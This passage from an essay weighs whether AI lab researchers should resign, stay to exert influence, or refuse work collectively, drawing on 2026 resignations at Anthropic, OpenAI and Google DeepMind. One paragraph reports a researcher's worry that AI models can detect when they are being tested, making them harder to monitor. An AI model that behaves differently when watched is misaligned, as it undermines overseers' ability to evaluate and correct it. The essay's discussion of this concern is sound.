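| Resigning in public | Adds nothing further, and may fulfil a duty to warn | Colleagues, voters and possible recruits may respond |
| Refusing together | Depends on whether the group refuses a task or leaves | The lab may have to stop |

Theories of complicity differ on how much refusing a task reduces an engineer's responsibility. For Lepora and Goodin, an engineer who refuses to train a dangerous ability into a model deserves less blame because they contribute less. Kutz could still call the engineer complicit in the finished model, because their other work is part of building it. Even so, refusing a task may be the best option for someone whose visa depends on the job.

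None of these choices undoes a researcher's past contributions. If a lab uses a former researcher's training method in next year's model, the researcher has still contributed to that model. A researcher who resigns to do the same work at a rival lab speeds up that lab instead.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at its rival Anthropic, before announcing on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned. He was 27 and said he was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

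Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Nolan, Coxon said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, in his view, understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. The Next Web reports that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems.

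He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that it would. He also worried that AI models can now detect when people are testing them, which makes them harder to monitor. Someone who thinks a lab does wrong only when it compromises safety may therefore find his resignation premature. But if the labs already wrong the public by risking people's lives, he did not need to wait for Anthropic to compromise safety before resigning.

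Coxon left Anthropic after four months. Employees' shares begin to vest after six, so he gave up all his Anthropic equity, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing for the company. He kept his OpenAI equity and still gains if OpenAI prospers, but he was hardly promoting it, since he accused it of irresponsibility in the same posts.

He also asked other lab researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". He did not say which conditions, and Forlini (2026) complained that he had not explained what people were supposed to do. A warning can be valuable without a plan, but colleagues are more likely to act on an appeal that names a specific action, such as refusing to start a particular training run.

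*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. By 13 September the posts had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023.

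Views don't show that anybody stopped working. Coxon's clearest effect was to prompt Hubinger and Marks to speak out too.

Several other people left labs in 2026. In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned, warning in a letter that the world was in peril and describing how hard it was to let values govern actions. The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and wrote in The New York Times that she objected to its approach to advertising in ChatGPT. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March on "principle" over its deal with the Pentagon, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026).

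In October, the research engineer Sofia Liguori left Google DeepMind over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she had joined in 2023 to work on electrical grids. In April, the day after Google announced a classified Pentagon contract, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. Her farewell letter urged colleagues to "stay human". Unlike Coxon, who was warning about systems that did not yet exist, Liguori could point to a signed contract.

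### The case for staying

Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at Anthropic. People who stay can argue that some safety work requires access to unreleased models, that insiders can influence a lab's decisions, and that the lab will need careful people in a crisis. 80,000 Hours accepts that such reasons can justify some jobs. For example, Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design Claude's character, work that would be hard to do from outside.

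Influence alone is a weaker reason to stay in capabilities work. Suppose a researcher's work adds one in ten million to the chance of catastrophe each year. The researcher has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of persuading the lab to take a precaution that lowers the risk by one in 10,000. The expected reduction is 0.001 × 0.0001, or one in ten million, which only cancels the harm. If the researcher could have the same influence from the safety team, moving there would keep the benefit without adding the harm. Influence therefore justifies staying only if executives listen to the researcher because of the capabilities work.

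In early 2026, Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to stop Google from giving the Pentagon its AI without firm limits. Turner (2026) recounts in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that about 250 colleagues signed his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. He also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, referred him to two senior policy staff, but Turner never received an evaluation of the proposal. Managers assured him that Google would not accept such a deal, but it signed one in April, and he left.

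The campaign had some effect. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, and The New York Times reported that Google employees' participation added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google. Google also stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. But the Pentagon contract set no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and Turner asks when a "seat at the table" would achieve anything if it achieved so little there. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. One dispute over military work can't show how much influence safety researchers have over a training run, though OpenAI's executives reportedly also rejected the employees' warning about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in.

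The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people's complaints to an organisation carry more weight if they might leave. Suppose an executive expects a release to earn $50 million, but losing a researcher who opposes it would cost $200 million. If the executive cares only about money, the objection changes the decision only when the researcher is more than 25% likely to resign over the release. A researcher who would never leave lacks this leverage and has to rely on persuasion.

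In 2018, Dean, Hassabis and others signed a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner argues that by staying after Google's deal, they taught others not to take their promises seriously. Dean left within a few months, although no public information ties his departure to the deal. Still, people can carry out a threat to resign only once, and if the most worried employees all leave first, fewer remain to object. Employees have the most influence while they are still at the lab and their managers believe they might leave.

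William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years and resigned in 2024, proposes a stricter standard in his essay *Principles for the AGI Race*. He argues that people building AGI should seek the broadest and most legitimate authority they can for their decisions, and should not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence that the benefits are greater. An employee can judge a lab by the same principles. Few developers worried about AGI could justify capabilities work under the second principle, because their estimates of benefit and harm depend on guesses. Safety work is easier to justify, provided that it does not mainly help the lab build something more dangerous.

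### Refusing together

Even if one engineer's exit changes nothing, a large enough group can make a difference by leaving together. In the imagined industry of 10,000 engineers, any 4,001 could stop the system this way. Engineers can avoid leaving in vain by signing a pledge to stop work only if enough others sign. A trusted outsider could keep the names secret until enough people have signed, so that nobody loses a job for joining a group that turns out to be too small.

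A small group may be enough. Turner judged that Google would not care if 100 random engineers quit but might listen to about ten people who were hard to replace. Approaching more people than the plan needs improves its chance of success. If ten must sign and each person asked has an independent 70% chance of agreeing, asking exactly ten succeeds only 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰), while asking 15 succeeds 72% of the time.

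OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how powerful a joint threat to resign can be. After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and he was back within five days. But they were defending a popular leader and probably the value of their own shares. If they refused work over safety, they would have to oppose their leaders and risk those shares.

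Google's staff have succeeded once and failed once in opposing Pentagon contracts. In 2018, thousands signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and several resigned. Google did not renew the contract. In 2026, nearly 600 employees signed a letter against a new Pentagon deal. The number of signatories later reached about 1,000, but Google kept the contract.

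Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that layoffs had since weakened workers' bargaining power. An engineer who resigned over Maven said companies hoped AI might replace some workers. After Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Many staff did not know about the new deal. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI and other companies had accepted similar terms.

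A strike over AI safety faces the same difficulty, because rivals may gain if only one lab's staff stop work. A pledge by staff at several labs to strike together would reduce that problem, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* would be obvious people to ask. Workers may also have more legal freedom than their employers to stop work together, because American antitrust law largely exempts unions that act in their members' own interests and do not conspire with employers.

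In May, Fortune (2026) reported that 98% of voting Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind backed a bid for union recognition. Their demands include a right to refuse work on moral grounds, according to Gizmodo. Such a right could protect individuals and may also help with a strike, because British law protects strikes mainly over matters such as pay, conditions and duties. A dispute about what staff must work on may therefore qualify for protection more easily than one about Google's customers. Strikers at a lab should keep its monitoring and security running, just as striking doctors should maintain emergency care.

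### Conditions to set in advance

A person's reason for staying can disappear so gradually that they don't notice, especially if their income and friendships depend on the job. It is therefore wise to decide in advance what would justify leaving. René Mayrhofer, a director at Google who resigned over the company's military ties, had "long ago decided" not to work for militaries engaged in offensive warfare (Business Today, 2026). He agreed to stay until 31 August to hand over his projects. An orderly handover matters most when the person leaving runs safety systems.

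The conditions should follow from the person's reason for staying.

| Reason for staying | When to go |
|---|---|
| Their tests can delay a dangerous release | The lab releases a model that failed a test it had promised to act on |
| They can influence decisions | After a year, they cannot name a decision that their objections changed |
| A worse lab would otherwise lead | Outside evaluators find their own lab no safer, or it refuses a fair limit that its rivals would verifiably accept |
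| The lab will need them in a crisis | A crisis comes, and executives ignore the people who urge caution |
| They cannot afford to lose the job or visa | They have enough savings or another sponsor |

Leaving may mean moving to safety work if that would solve the problem. Other situations require an employee to refuse immediately, whether or not they are ready to resign, such as when a manager tells them to hide a failed test from a regulator.

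Employees can tell their conditions for resigning to a friend who owns no shares in the lab, and agree to explain any change. New evidence can justify a change, but the friend should hear it before the employee decides to stay. Employees should also build savings without counting on shares that have not vested. Otherwise they may keep putting off leaving until the next shares vest.
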